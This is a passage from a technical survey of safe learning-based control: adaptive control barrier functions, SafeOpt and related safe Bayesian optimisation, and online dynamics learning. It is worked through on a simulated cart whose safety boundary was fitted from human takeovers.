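- **A drone in an unknown crosswind.** It had to fly through a gap of 0.4 m. The robust filter's worst-case margins closed the gap, so the drone stopped in front of it. The adaptive filter let it through.

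#### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | Without persistent excitation | With persistent excitation |
|---|---|---|
| Gutierrez and Hoagg | Safe; the margin never grows but may remain | The margin shrinks to zero |
| Fisher and colleagues | Safe; the margin shrinks to a small chosen constant | The same guarantee |
| Kamaldar | Safe; the filter allows at least every action that a robust CBF allows | The estimates also converge to the true values |

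The results of Fisher and colleagues are the strongest evidence against claim 4, because their method removes even the unnecessary caution without needing informative data. It does so for a narrower class of systems, in which the known part of the dynamics is linear and the inputs can cancel the unknown part directly. All three methods were tested only in simulation.

### When the safe set itself was fitted

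All three methods assume that the engineer knows the safe set and is uncertain only about the dynamics. For the filtered cart, the safe set itself is uncertain because it came from takeovers. If the team gave B_fit to an adaptive filter, the theorems would guarantee only that the cart never leaves the region where B_fit is positive. The cart would still stay 0.10 m further back than necessary, however well the filter learned the dynamics.

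With a permissive boundary, the same guarantee would be harmful. Raising the true B by 0.05 produces an exact barrier function for a rail 1.05 m long. An adaptive filter using it would satisfy its theorem at every moment and still let the cart roll off the real rail, which ends at 1.00 m.

Methods that waste less space also leave less room for an error in the set. If the safe following distance in Kamaldar's cruise-control test had been 1 m longer than the engineer thought, the robust filter would have kept the car safe by accident, with 1.81 m to spare, but the adaptive filter would have brought it 0.83 m too close.

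An adaptive method can still learn the dynamics, like an unknown slope or unknown friction, if the team can say exactly what counts as failure, such as passing 1.00 m. But even then, the cart's true boundary depends on how hard it can brake, which none of the three theories covers. Kamaldar's proof that a safe action always exists assumes the action can be as large as necessary, and Fisher and colleagues leave limits on the inputs to future work. If the cart could brake without limit, it could stop anywhere on the rail, so its point of no return would be the end of the rail.

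### The costs of a wrong boundary

Adaptive control barrier functions (CBFs) can keep a system safe without persistent excitation, but this does not show that an error in the fitted boundary is harmless.

#### Lost use

A strict boundary worsens performance on every run, and the loss can be greater than a few seconds. If the cart has to load a box at 0.95 m, it will never get there, because B_fit stops even the slowest cart at 0.90 m. The robust filter similarly kept Kamaldar's drone safe but prevented it from doing its job.

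An operator would see a cart that cannot reach the loading point and might reasonably conclude that the loading point was unsafe.

#### A permissive stretch that nobody has reached

A boundary can be too strict wherever the system goes and too permissive elsewhere. So far, B_fit has been 0.10 below the true function at every speed, which is a simplification. Suppose instead that the training runs covered only speeds from 0.25 to 0.5 m/s. The fitted edge is at 0.875 m for the lower speed and 0.80 m for the higher one, and the network continues it in a straight line:

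fitted edge = 0.95 − 0.3v

The true boundary, 1.00 − 0.4v², curves inward as speed rises. It crosses the fitted boundary at about 0.89 m/s, and above that speed the fitted boundary is too permissive. At 1.2 m/s, the fitted boundary is at 0.59 m and the true one at about 0.42 m. With γ at 10 per second, the filter would let the cart hold that speed until 0.47 m. Even with full braking from there, the cart would reach the end of the rail at about 0.34 m/s.

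This error has no effect as long as the cart never exceeds 0.5 m/s, so years of operation without a fall would not reveal it.

#### A new controller

The error starts to matter when the team installs a faster controller. The old controller never proposed holding 1.2 m/s, so the filter's error about that action had no effect. For the new controller, that action is critical. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the critical set changes with the nominal policy but leave open how much new sampling a changing policy requires.

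A filter can end up working with a different controller even if nobody deliberately replaces the old one, because learned controllers change all the time. Further training changed the Atari agent's behaviour, and it found a corner of the screen where its filter missed the danger. A filter's safety record with one controller is therefore weak evidence that it will be safe with the next.

### Worn brakes

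The true boundary can also move while the fitted one stays where it is. Suppose the cart's brakes wear until they can slow it by at most 0.5 m/s². Stopping from 0.5 m/s then takes

0.25 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.25 m

and the point of no return moves from 0.90 to 0.75 m. The fitted edge is still at 0.80 m. A boundary that was 10 cm too strict is now 5 cm too permissive, although nobody has changed the filter.

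The filter lets the cart hold 0.5 m/s until 0.75 m, now the last point from which full braking can stop it before the end, and then requires only gentle braking at first. Even if the brakes deliver everything the filter requires up to their new limit, a cart whose controller keeps pushing forward goes off the end at about 0.1 m/s.

The effect depends on speed. With worn brakes, the true boundary is at 1.00 − v², while the fitted one is still at 0.90 − 0.4v². They cross at about 0.41 m/s, so the fitted boundary remains stricter than the true one for slower carts. A cart approaching at 0.45 m/s would stop about a centimetre from the end.

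At 0.5 m/s, the strict edge stayed on the safe side until the brakes had lost half their strength. An exact boundary would have become too permissive as soon as the brakes began to wear, so an accurate boundary can be less safe than a strict one if the team doesn't keep it up to date.

Whether the log gives warning of brake wear depends on the controller. If the controller keeps pushing the cart towards the edge, the filter commands nearly full braking on every run, so the log shows the wear well before the boundary becomes dangerous. If the task ends at 0.60 m and the controller always brakes gently, the worn brakes can still deliver the braking it commands. The first sign of wear might then be a fall, after someone gives the cart a task further along the rail.

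The adaptive methods do not yet solve this problem. All three treat the unknown parameters as constant, and Kamaldar leaves slowly changing ones to future work. The second filter of Fisher and colleagues comes closest because it allows for actuators of unknown strength. But wear reduces the maximum braking force, and their theory does not yet include limits on force. The engineer can instead repeat the full stop from 0.40 m often enough to detect the wear before the brakes lose half their strength, and update the filter with each result.

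## Expanding the safe region from inside when the constraint is unknown

A team can expand an overly strict safety boundary without running an unsafe test, as long as each test shows how much safety margin was left. Safe equilibrium exploration does this when the team knows what counts as failure but not how the system moves. SafeOpt (Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause, 2015) does so when the safety constraint has no known formula and the team can only measure it one test at a time.

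Its original purpose was tuning, which means finding the machine setting that performs best without ever trying one that breaks a safety limit. It repeats three steps:

1. Run a test at a point the team has already certified as safe.
2. Use the reading to certify points nearby.
3. Choose the next test from the certified points whose readings could enlarge the certified set.

Engineers have used SafeOpt and its extensions to tune medical devices, quadrotors and a robot arm, according to *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025).

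In each test, the cart starts braking at position x from 0.5 m/s, and the reading is the length of rail left in front of it when it stops. If it starts braking at 0.80 m, it stops at 0.90 m and the reading is 0.10 m. The true margin is therefore g(x) = 0.90 − x, which reaches zero at the point of no return. The team doesn't know this formula and sees only the readings.

### Confidence bounds from a Gaussian process

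SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process to estimate the margin at positions nobody has tested. The model needs a kernel, a formula for how closely the margins at two positions are related. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2w²)

where s is the typical size of a margin and w, the length scale, sets how quickly the relation fades with distance. After n readings, the estimated margin at x and its variance are

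μ_n(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ y

σ_n²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y is the list of readings, τ² is the variance of the sensor noise, K holds the kernel values between tested positions, and k(x) holds those between x and each tested position. The confidence bounds are

lower_n(x) = μ_n(x) − β σ_n(x) and upper_n(x) = μ_n(x) + β σ_n(x)

where β sets how cautious the team is.

Suppose s is 0.20 m, w is 0.10 m, τ is 0.005 m and β is 2. The cart brakes at 0.80 m and the sensor reads 0.09 m, which is 1 cm too low. The lower bound at 0.80 m is 0.08 m, or 2 cm below the true value. It falls as x moves away from the test and reaches zero at about 0.822 m. At 1.00 m, where the reading gives almost no information, the bound is about −0.38 m.

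The position of the zero depends heavily on the length scale. With the same reading, doubling the length scale to 0.20 m would move the zero to 0.844 m, and a length scale of 0.50 m would move it to 0.91 m, past the point of no return.

In theory, β must be large enough for the bounds to hold simultaneously at every position and after every test. The required value depends on a norm that measures how strongly the true function varies relative to the kernel. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) note in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* that this norm is hard to estimate, so researchers usually fix β at a constant. They use 2, which limits the risk of each test separately but not of the whole series. Under the model, a point whose lower bound is exactly zero then has a 2.3 per cent chance of being unsafe. If a team ran 100 such tests with independent errors, the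 chance of at least one unsafe test would be about 90 per cent.

### The certified set, expanders and the reachable set

The original SafeOpt uses the Gaussian process only for bounds at certified points. To certify new points it relies on an assumed Lipschitz constant L for the margin. If S_{n−1} is the certified set before the latest reading, the new set is

S_n = {x′ : lower_n(x) − L |x − x′| ≥ 0 for some x in S_{n−1}}

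A point joins the safe set if its margin would still be positive after falling at the fastest allowed rate from the lower bound on the margin at some certified point. The team must know at least one safe point in advance to start the procedure.

An expander is a certified point where a good reading could enlarge the set:

G_n = {x in S_n : upper_n(x) − L |x − x′| ≥ 0 for some x′ outside S_n}

SafeOpt uses the lower bound to certify points as safe and the upper bound to find expanders, which are certified points where a test result at the upper bound would allow more points to be certified. It also tracks the certified points that might perform best. It next tests the expander or possible best point with the widest interval between its bounds. A team that only wants to find the boundary can ignore performance and test only expanders.

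Even perfect use of this rule has a limit. If the team can learn each margin only to within δ, one round of expansion from a set S can reach at most

R_δ(S) = S ∪ {x′ : g(x) − δ − L |x − x′| ≥ 0 for some x in S}

Applying R_δ repeatedly until the set stops changing gives the reachable set. SafeOpt guarantees that, with high probability, every test is safe and the final setting performs within a chosen tolerance of the best one in the reachable set. The guarantee does not cover settings outside that set, even if they perform better.

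### The cart under three smoothness bounds

Suppose earlier runs have certified braking points up to 0.80 m, and each reading's lower bound is at worst 0.02 m below the truth. A test at x then certifies every position up to

x + (0.88 − x) / L

The true margin changes by exactly 1 m per metre of rail, so the correct bound is L = 1. The table gives the last certified position if the team always tests at the current edge.

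| Tests so far | L = 1 (correct) | L = 2 (too high) | L = 0.5 (too low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 m | 0.80 m | 0.80 m |
| 1 | 0.88 m | 0.84 m | 0.96 m |
| 2 | 0.88 m | 0.86 m | The cart has fallen |
| 3 | 0.88 m | 0.87 m | |

With L = 1, one test moves the edge to 0.88 m, where it stops because the lower bound there is zero. The sensor's uncertainty keeps it 2 cm short of the true boundary. With L = 2, each test halves the remaining distance to 0.88 m, and after seven tests the edge is within a millimetre of it. With L = 0.5, a reading taken at a safe position certifies 0.96 m as safe, but if the team brakes there, the cart goes off the end at about 0.39 m/s.

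As in safe equilibrium exploration, an L that is far too high can stop the expansion. The value of L also determines which tests are worth running. Suppose the upper bound is at most 0.02 m above the truth. With L = 1, a reading at any position could certify points up to 0.92 m, so every certified position is an expander and a stop from 0.40 m is as useful as one from 0.80 m. With L = 2, a reading at x could certify points only up to 0.46 + x/2, so only tests at x > 0.68 m could extend the certified set past 0.80 m.

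### Choosing tests by what they reveal

A wide confidence interval doesn't necessarily mean that a test there will settle whether some other point is safe. Information-theoretic safe exploration (ISE), the method of Bottero and colleagues, measures that directly. For any point z, let Ψ(z) be 1 if z is safe and 0 if it is not, and let p be the model's probability that z is unsafe. The uncertainty about Ψ(z) is its entropy:

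H[Ψ(z)] = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is zero when the model is certain and largest, at 0.69, when p is one half. The value of a test at x is the amount by which its reading y would reduce this entropy, averaged over the readings the model expects:

I(x, z) = H[Ψ(z)] − E_y( H[Ψ(z)] after reading y at x )

ISE searches for the pair (x, z) with the largest value, where x must be in the certified set and z can be anywhere. On the cart after one reading, z = 1.00 m has an entropy of about 0.69, but a test near 0.82 m would barely change it because the two positions are only weakly related. A point closer to the edge has lower entropy, but the same test could change it more. In a simulated pendulum task, ISE therefore chose tests close to the edge of the certified set.

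The exact average has no closed formula, so Bottero and colleagues replace the entropy with a bell-shaped curve that closely matches it and whose average has one. They also drop the Lipschitz constant and certify every point whose lower bound is at least zero. In the earlier cart example, this rule would certify positions up to 0.822 m after one reading.

If the certified set stops growing, the model's uncertainty inside it provably shrinks below any chosen level eventually. This rules out stopping early because the team skipped tests it could have run safely. The theorem does not guarantee that the set reaches the true boundary.

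Bottero and colleagues compared ISE with StageOpt, a version of SafeOpt that finishes expanding the safe set before it looks for the best setting. On 100 random two-dimensional functions, ISE certified at least as much of the domain as StageOpt did with any Lipschitz constant L they tried. On a one-dimensional function, StageOpt did worse when L was too high, because it ran out of expanders near the threshold, and when L was too low, because it wasted tests in obviously safe places. In these comparisons, a wrong L only slowed StageOpt down, because Bottero and colleagues had changed it to certify points from the Gaussian process. Under the original rule, which the cart table follows, StageOpt also certifies unsafe points when L is too low.

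On the pendulum, ISE certified the full set of safe controllers within 50 tests. Bottero and colleagues report that all the algorithms violated safety at comparable rates on the random functions, so ISE was more efficient but not safer.

### Learning the dynamics with ActSafe

SafeOpt treats each run as a single measurement and ignores what happened during it. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) instead learns a model of the system's motion from every step. Like safe equilibrium exploration, it assumes that the failures are known, here written as a cost for each state and action, and that the function giving the next state is unknown.

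A Gaussian process supplies an estimate of that function and an uncertainty σ at every state and action. Together they define a set of plausible models. ActSafe allows a policy π, meaning a complete rule for choosing actions, only if

max over plausible models f of J_c(π, f) ≤ d

where J_c is the expected total cost of an episode and d is the allowed budget. Among the allowed policies, it runs the one whose path passes through the most uncertain states and actions. The new data shrink the set of plausible models, more policies pass the test, and after a fixed number of episodes ActSafe switches to maximising reward. It thus sets aside whole episodes for exploration, whereas some other methods collect data only when the safety filter needs them.

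As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true expected cost stays within budget in every episode. They also bound the number of episodes needed to come close to the best policy in the reachable set. The bound grows with at least the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64 or more. A guarantee on expected cost is weaker than a guarantee of no failures. If a fall off the rail costs 1 and the budget d is 0.01, the guarantee still allows the cart to fall once in 100 episodes on average.

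In practice, ActSafe needed far fewer episodes. On a simulated pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, it incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version that used the average model instead of the worst plausible one and an exploration method with no safety rule both incurred safety costs. After exploration, ActSafe earned less reward than either.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much they disagreed. Each algorithm first collected 200,000 steps of warm-up data with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. ActSafe then broke the constraints much less than three rival methods on three navigation and pushing tasks, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them. On versions with sparse rewards, it exceeded the budget once. The warm-up was less than 5 per cent of all the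 data and resembles supervised practice before deployment, but on the cart it would probably include falls.

As and colleagues also note that a safety filter can keep any learning algorithm safe but can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration, so nothing guarantees that the algorithm finds a good policy.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Recent variants of SafeOpt replace assumptions that seldom hold on real machines. Most versions assume that sensor noise has thin tails and the same known bound everywhere. In their 2025 paper, Tokmak and colleagues instead draw random samples from a model of the noise and use the largest as the bound. When they learn one function, their configuration requires 71 samples before the first test and 171 before the 200th. In a one-dimensional example whose noise had heavy tails and grew with the setting being tested, standard bounds led to unsafe tests and the new ones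 did not. But the standard method assumed a noise level of 0.00001, far below the real noise, so the comparison mainly shows the harm of a wrong noise assumption. The new method also tuned two controller parameters of a simulated robot arm over 200 tests, none of them unsafe. Its guarantee holds at the 90 per cent level, with 99.9 per cent confidence in the sampled noise bound.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) removes the smoothness bound. The method draws many random functions, adjusts each to fit the readings, and takes the lowest and highest values at each point as the bounds. Its model can include sudden jumps. In 20 tests on a real rotary pendulum, the method tuned two controller gains with no violation. The guarantee covers each test separately at 90 per cent, which on its own would allow about two unsafe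 tests in 20. The choice of random functions now carries the assumption about smoothness, and the bounds fail if the true function is unlike them.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) covers random motion, such as a rover skidding on sand, when the probabilities of each movement are known but the unsafe places are not. The robot heads for a new place only if every point where it might land is safe. In the version for grids, it must also have a guaranteed safe route back to the start. Shinde and colleagues compared this with an adapted version of an earlier goal-seeking method from Turchetta and colleagues that ignores randomness.

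| Simulated test | Runs per method | Violations, earlier method | Violations, new method | Goal reached, earlier method | Goal reached, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot on a grid | 80 | 65% | 0% | 35% | 100% |
| Ground robot, continuous positions | 425 | 49.8% | 6.8% | 41.8% | 70.4% |
| Robot arm pushing containers | 55 | 50.9% | 0–3.6% | 36.4% | 76.4–81.8% |

The ranges in the last row come from two assumed noise levels. Assuming the higher level prevented all violations, but the goal was reached less often. Shinde and colleagues attribute the remaining violations in the continuous-position case mainly to poorly chosen Gaussian process settings. They also tested a real arm in two arrangements of snack cans weighted with rocks, and it reached its goal both times without tipping a can too far.

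### Why a takeover is not a margin

All of these methods need a numerical measurement that shrinks as the system approaches danger. A takeover provides only a yes or a no, which is the main obstacle to using these methods on a filter fitted to takeovers.

Suppose the team records +1 for a cart that stops in time and −1 for one that doesn't, with no sensor noise. The true function now jumps from +1 to −1 at 0.90 m, so no finite L is correct. The team picks L = 20 per metre, which would let the value fall from +1 to −1 over 10 cm, so each safe test certifies another 5 cm. The edge goes from 0.80 m to 0.85 m, then 0.90 m, then 0.95 m, and the next test at the edge sends the cart off the rail. Every safe test reads +1, so the steps stay at 5 cm instead of shrinking with the margin, as they would with graded readings.

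An overseer's takeovers are even less informative, because they depend on her caution as well as on where the boundary is. But the team can get a margin from a takeover by logging what happened next. When she took control at 0.81 m and braked fully, the cart stopped with 9 cm of rail left. With a lower bound of 7 cm on that margin and L = 1, this record is enough to certify braking points up to 0.88 m. If she had braked at only 1.0 m/s², the cart would have stopped with 6.5 cm left, and the reading would have understated the margin, which is an error on the safe side.

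### Signals that could stand in

Any substitute for the true margin has to fall steadily as the system approaches failure and reach zero by the time failure becomes unavoidable.

**Distance** is the easiest to measure, but distance at a given moment ignores speed and braking. The smallest distance during a whole run, including the stop, accounts for both. One example is the rail left after a full stop. Tokmak and colleagues used similar readings on the rotary pendulum, subtracting the largest arm and pendulum angles in each run from limits of 90 and 45 degrees, respectively. Such a reading applies only to the controller that produced the run, so to use it for a filter, the team must test the filter's fallback action, such as full braking.

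**Time to collision** divides the distance by the speed. It suits failures such as tailgating, but it assumes the speed stays constant. A fixed threshold is also correct at only one speed. At the cart's point of no return, the time to collision is 0.1 s at 0.25 m/s, 0.2 s at 0.5 m/s and 0.4 s at 1 m/s. A threshold of 0.2 s would let a cart moving at 1 m/s reach 0.80 m, which is 20 cm past its point of no return.

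Physical measurements of a failure can stay flat until it is too late to prevent it. A container's tilt, for example, is zero until the robot touches it. Shinde and colleagues therefore added a term that rises as the arm approaches a container, to give the Gaussian process a gradual signal. That term assumes that being near a container is dangerous, but the arm had to touch at least one to reach its goal.

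Repeating a control many times turns a yes-or-no outcome into a number between 0 and 1, the share of runs that end safely. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) describes a method that uses repeated runs to estimate each control's probability of staying in a known safe region, then expands outward from controls that pass a threshold. This works when the probability declines gradually. On a cart whose stopping distance varies between 8 and 12 cm, every stop that begins by 0.88 m is safe, so tests at 0.80 m don't show how close the edge is. The method also accepts some failures by design, since a threshold of 90 per cent allows one run in ten to leave the safe region.

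Measuring distance or time to collision requires a sensor that can detect the hazard, and a team with such a sensor may not need takeovers to locate the hazard. The team still has to learn how the machine brakes or turns, and the graded reading helps with this. None of these signals is available for a failure that only a person can recognise.

### Smoothness, gaps and dimension

The smoothness bound remains an assumption even with good readings. Tokmak and colleagues report that a tight bound on the kernel's norm is notoriously difficult to get and that the Lipschitz constant is usually unknown. Methods that estimate them from data are either rules of thumb or have guarantees that hold only for typical functions, not for the worst case.

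An estimate of L from recorded data can be too low. The cart's margin is 1.00 − p − 0.4v², so it falls with speed at a rate of 0.8v. In trials up to 0.5 m/s, the team would never see the margin fall by more than 0.4 m for each extra metre per second. If the team uses 0.4 as L for speed, a lower bound of 0.38 m on the margin at 0.50 m and 0.5 m/s certifies speeds up to 1.45 m/s at the same position. The cart can stop from there only at speeds up to about 1.12 m/s.

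The search can also fail to cross a gap between safe regions. Suppose the team tunes a controller gain, and the cart stops in time at values from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 5 but shakes and overruns at values around 3. If L is correct, every stretch that a reading certifies contains only safe values, so a team that starts at 1.5 can never reach 4. In tests by Brogat-Motte and colleagues, strict thresholds slowed the search near their limits and could confine it to the safe region connected to the starting point. The average squared error of the predicted safety probabilities was 0.70 with the strictest threshold and 0.002 with no threshold, where 1 is the largest possible error.

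Data from a similar system can provide a second starting point. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, 2026) describes a method for tuning mobile-phone antennas, where one test can take up to a day. The method finds the antenna that behaves most like the one being tuned on one parameter, such as beam width, and copies ten of its data points for another parameter, such as tilt. In one example, this created three separate safe regions. The method assumes that antennas similar in one respect are similar in the other, which held in the paper's simulations. A team with a fleet of carts could do the same, but readings from a cart with better brakes would lead the team to treat positions as safe where the cart being tested could not stop.

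The number of variables also limits these methods. SafeOpt checks every point on a grid, and Bottero and colleagues consider such methods difficult to apply with more than three variables. ISE needs no grid and expanded the certified set in a problem with five variables, but choosing each test requires searching over twice as many variables as the problem has. With nine and ten variables, Bottero and colleagues limited each search to a random line through the space. ActSafe handles camera images by using neural networks, but its safety proof doesn't hold for them.

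## Collecting data while the filter runs when the dynamics are unknown

A fitted boundary can be wrong because the team does not know which states count as failures, or because it does not know how the system moves. On the cart, these unknowns are the position of the rail's end and the strength of the brakes. SafeOpt and related methods learn an unknown constraint from measured margins. The methods in this section assume that the team knows which states to avoid but has to learn the dynamics.

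Dynamics are easier to learn because every control cycle provides data about them. The log records the cart's speed, the command and the speed a moment later, which together measure how the cart responds. Exploration can therefore stay well inside the safe region, as with the full stop from 0.40 m, but such runs don't show where the rail ends.

Adaptive CBFs also learn the dynamics during operation, but they use whatever data the controller produces. Three of the five schemes below automatically determine when to collect data.

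### Braking before the filter runs out of actions

A filter that allows for uncertain dynamics can run out of permitted actions. Suppose it accepts an action u only if

estimated dB/dt − β × σ(x, u) + γ(B) ≥ 0

where σ is a Gaussian process's uncertainty about dB/dt under that action. If σ is large for every action, none passes, and the filter's optimisation problem is infeasible, meaning that it has no solution. This tends to happen when the filter is most needed. A cart whose controller mostly drives forward collects data about driving forward, and it turns out to know too little about braking only when it has to brake.

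Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, prevent this by testing the safe action early. For a system with one action, let w be the estimated effect of a unit of action on dB/dt, and let σ_w be the uncertainty of that effect. Braking harder improves the worst case only if |w| is larger than βσ_w. The method therefore monitors

λ† = β²σ_w² − w²

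When the action has several dimensions, λ† is the smallest eigenvalue of β²Σ − wwᵀ, where Σ is the matrix of uncertainties. While λ† is negative, at least one direction of action is certain to help, so a large enough action in that direction passes the filter. When λ† rises to a threshold just below zero, the method acts in that direction, measures the response and adds it to the data.

At 0.5 m/s, each extra 1 m/s² of acceleration lowers the cart's dB/dt by 0.4, so w is −0.4. If σ_w is 0.15 and β is 2, λ† is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07 and the filter works normally. σ_w rises as the cart moves into conditions where it has never braked. With a threshold of −0.01 on λ†, the cart makes a test stop when σ_w reaches about 0.194. At 0.20, the filter could no longer guarantee that braking raises dB/dt.

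Castañeda and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the system stays inside the safe region if B is a valid CBF for the true system, λ† is negative at the start, and there is a known bound on how irregular the unknown dynamics are. The proof also assumes unlimited control input, so it does not cover a cart with limited braking.

The test used a simulated car with uncertain mass and rolling resistance. The car's target speed was 24 m/s, but it had to stay 1.8 seconds behind another car doing 14 m/s. Starting without data, it braked from time to time while the road ahead was still clear, and it stayed safe. Without this test braking, λ† became positive, the filter became infeasible when the gap closed, and the car broke the limit. The car also broke the limit with a filter that treated the wrong model as correct. A car with good prior data needed no test braking. The comparison used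 one simulated drive per method.

The test stops provide the prompt to collect data that was missing when learning on the cart stopped too early. They keep the direction of the brakes' effect clear but can leave its size uncertain. In the cart example, λ† is −0.07 even though the brakes could still have anywhere from 0.25 to 1.75 times their estimated effect. The method also records ordinary driving at regular intervals to make the filter less cautious.

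### Exploring once no action passes

Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, start exploring only when the filter is about to become infeasible. Their method needs neither a backup controller nor a prior model of the dynamics. It calculates a lower and an upper confidence bound on dB/dt for each action, and the filter allows an action if

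lower bound + γ(B) ≥ ε/2

where ε is a safety margin. As soon as no action passes with room to spare, the method switches to the action with the highest upper bound, the one that might turn out safest. Bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among options of unknown value, use the same optimistic rule. The method holds the action for a time Δt, measures the response, updates the model and checks the filter again.

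The first guess can be bad. If nothing is known about the cart's motor, full acceleration and full braking have the same upper bound, so the cart may accelerate towards the edge. The measurement then shows that this was the wrong direction.

The safety theorem assumes that:

- B is known, and under the true dynamics some available action always achieves dB/dt + γ(B) ≥ ε;
- the state never changes faster than a known rate L_x;
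- the unknown dynamics have a known bound on their irregularity, and the sensor noise has thin tails;
- the system starts far enough inside the region that γ(B) is at least ε.

If Δt is short enough, the system then stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ and collects at most N measurements, for a number N that the theorem specifies. The proof has three steps:

1. When the method explores, the best lower bound is at most ε/2 − γ(B), while the true best rate is at least ε − γ(B). The bounds for the chosen action are therefore at least ε/2 apart, and measuring it is informative.
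2. The model's total uncertainty over a series of measurements grows more slowly than their number, so at most N of them can be this informative.
3. Before the system can leave the region, γ(B) has to fall from ε/2 to zero. If Δt is short, the system has time for N measurements first, after which the filter is feasible everywhere in the region.

The third step requires

Δt < ε / (2 × L_γ × L_B × L_x × N)

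where L_γ and L_B limit how fast γ and B can change. The theorem as printed has the inequality the other way round, but the proof and the discussion of sampling frequency both need a short Δt. N grows at least as fast as 1/ε², so halving the margin means sampling at least eight times as often.

Adding a margin shortens the stretch of rail the cart can use. With the exact B, full braking at the true boundary only holds B at zero, leaving no margin. Suppose the team assumes braking of 1.0 m/s² instead of 1.25, so that B = 1.00 − p − 0.5v². The edge at 0.5 m/s then moves back from 0.90 to 0.875 m, and full braking there raises B at 0.125 m/s, which can serve as ε. This margin shrinks as the cart slows and vanishes at rest, so the assumption still fails for a stationary cart. With γ at 10 per second, the guarantee depends on the measurements the cart takes while B falls from about 6 mm to zero.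 If the cart is accelerating at 1.25 m/s², B falls that far in under 6 milliseconds. If the cart needed 50 measurements, each could last only about 0.1 milliseconds.

In the simulations, Δt was 0.01 milliseconds. The method started with ten data points, which it used only to set up the Gaussian process. In a simulation of one car following another, the filter became feasible again after about six seconds of exploration, and the car never broke the distance limit. A quadrotor recovered after about two seconds. Its thrust could reach about 1,500 times the acceleration of gravity, so the limit on its actions can hardly have mattered.

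Capone and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from different starting points and compared their rule with random exploratory actions. Their rule failed when sampling was slow, but less often than random actions did. They note that many real systems can't sample arbitrarily fast, and that exploring before the filter becomes infeasible might improve the method.

### Taking a detour only if it is safe and affordable

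*Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, by Naveed, Singh and colleagues, describes dual-gatekeeper, which looks for useful experiments at every planning step instead of waiting until the filter is in difficulty. It commits only to experiments that pass two checks. The method builds on gatekeeper, an earlier design that follows a plan only if the system can switch safely to a fallback policy afterwards.

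The method assumes that the unknown parameters are constant and lie in a known range, and that disturbances have a known limit. It keeps every parameter value that is consistent with all the data so far. In each planning step, it

1. calculates a cautious plan that is safe for every remaining parameter value;
2. generates detours of different lengths that should reveal more about the parameters, each ending where the cautious plan can take over;
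3. rejects detours that it cannot certify as safe, or whose predicted extra cost would exceed what is left of a fixed budget;
4. follows the remaining detour with the highest score, which is the predicted shrinkage of the parameter range, discounted for longer detours.

If no detour passes, the system follows the cautious plan.

Suppose the team knows that the cart's brakes supply between 0.625 and 1.5 m/s² and that a measurement can be wrong by up to 0.05 m/s². The cautious plan puts the edge at 0.80 m. Stopping fully from 0.40 m and then returning to 0.5 m/s adds about 0.4 seconds. If the reading is 1.22 m/s², the range narrows to 1.17–1.27 m/s², and the edge moves to about 0.89 m. Because the method stores informative data, one stop can be enough, whereas persistent excitation would require repeated stops. The result depends on the brakes staying the same. If they wore down to 0.5 m/s²,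 no value would fit both the old and new readings. Naveed and colleagues leave changing parameters to future work.

In a simulated car race, the friction between tyres and road was unknown. Each method had ten trials of up to ten laps, and a trial counted as safe only if the car completed all ten laps without a violation. The planner's initial friction value varied between trials, while the true value stayed the same.

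| Method | Safe trials out of 10 | Average lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Racing controller, no safety check | 3 | 5.0 s |
| Racing and exploration in one weighted objective, no safety check | 2 | 7.9 s |
| Fallback policy only | 10 | 17.0 s |
| Racing controller with gatekeeper | 10 | 15.7 s |
| Weighted objective with gatekeeper | 8 | 21.6 s |
| Dual-gatekeeper | 10 | 8.1 s |

The racing controller with gatekeeper was safe but hardly got faster, because it never narrowed its range of possible friction values. Dual-gatekeeper took 17 to 18 seconds for its first lap and 6.5 to 7.7 seconds for its last. It removed 95.5 per cent of the uncertainty about friction and used under a quarter of its budget.

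The safety check in this race simulated each plan with randomly sampled friction values and disturbances, and accepted the plan if a large enough share of the simulations stayed safe. This is weaker than a proof, and the weighted method failed twice despite the same kind of check. Ten safe trials are also weak evidence, since a method that fails one trial in five has about a one in ten chance of passing all ten. In two simulated quadrotor flights, the check instead required a computed tube around the planned path to stay inside the limits. Both flights had a cost almost a fifth lower than that of the cautious plan.

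### Loosening the filter as the model improves

A better model can also widen the region the filter allows without deliberate experiments. *Barrier Bayesian Linear Regression* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2022) starts with a nominal model and a known limit ρ on its error in dB/dt. A filter that always assumes the worst error keeps the system in the smaller region where B is at least ρ. The method learns the actual error from recent data and uses it to relax the filter.

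The learned correction is a weighted sum of powers of B, so it is zero on the edge whatever the weights are. The filter falls back on the worst-case limit ρ there, so a bad estimate cannot push the system out. The method then blends the actions of the cautious and learned filters, giving the learned one more influence as its uncertainty falls.

Brunke and colleagues simulated a pendulum that must not swing past the upright position. The nominal model's mass was off by 4 per cent, and ρ was 0.5 on a scale where B is at most 1, so the cautious region had half the area of the full one. The cautious filter kept the pendulum inside this region. The learning filter let it reach the true edge, much like a filter that knew the exact dynamics. Only the unfiltered controller left the safe region. The method learns from the last 0.2 seconds of ordinary operation, so it never deliberately explores and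 soon loses what it learned elsewhere.

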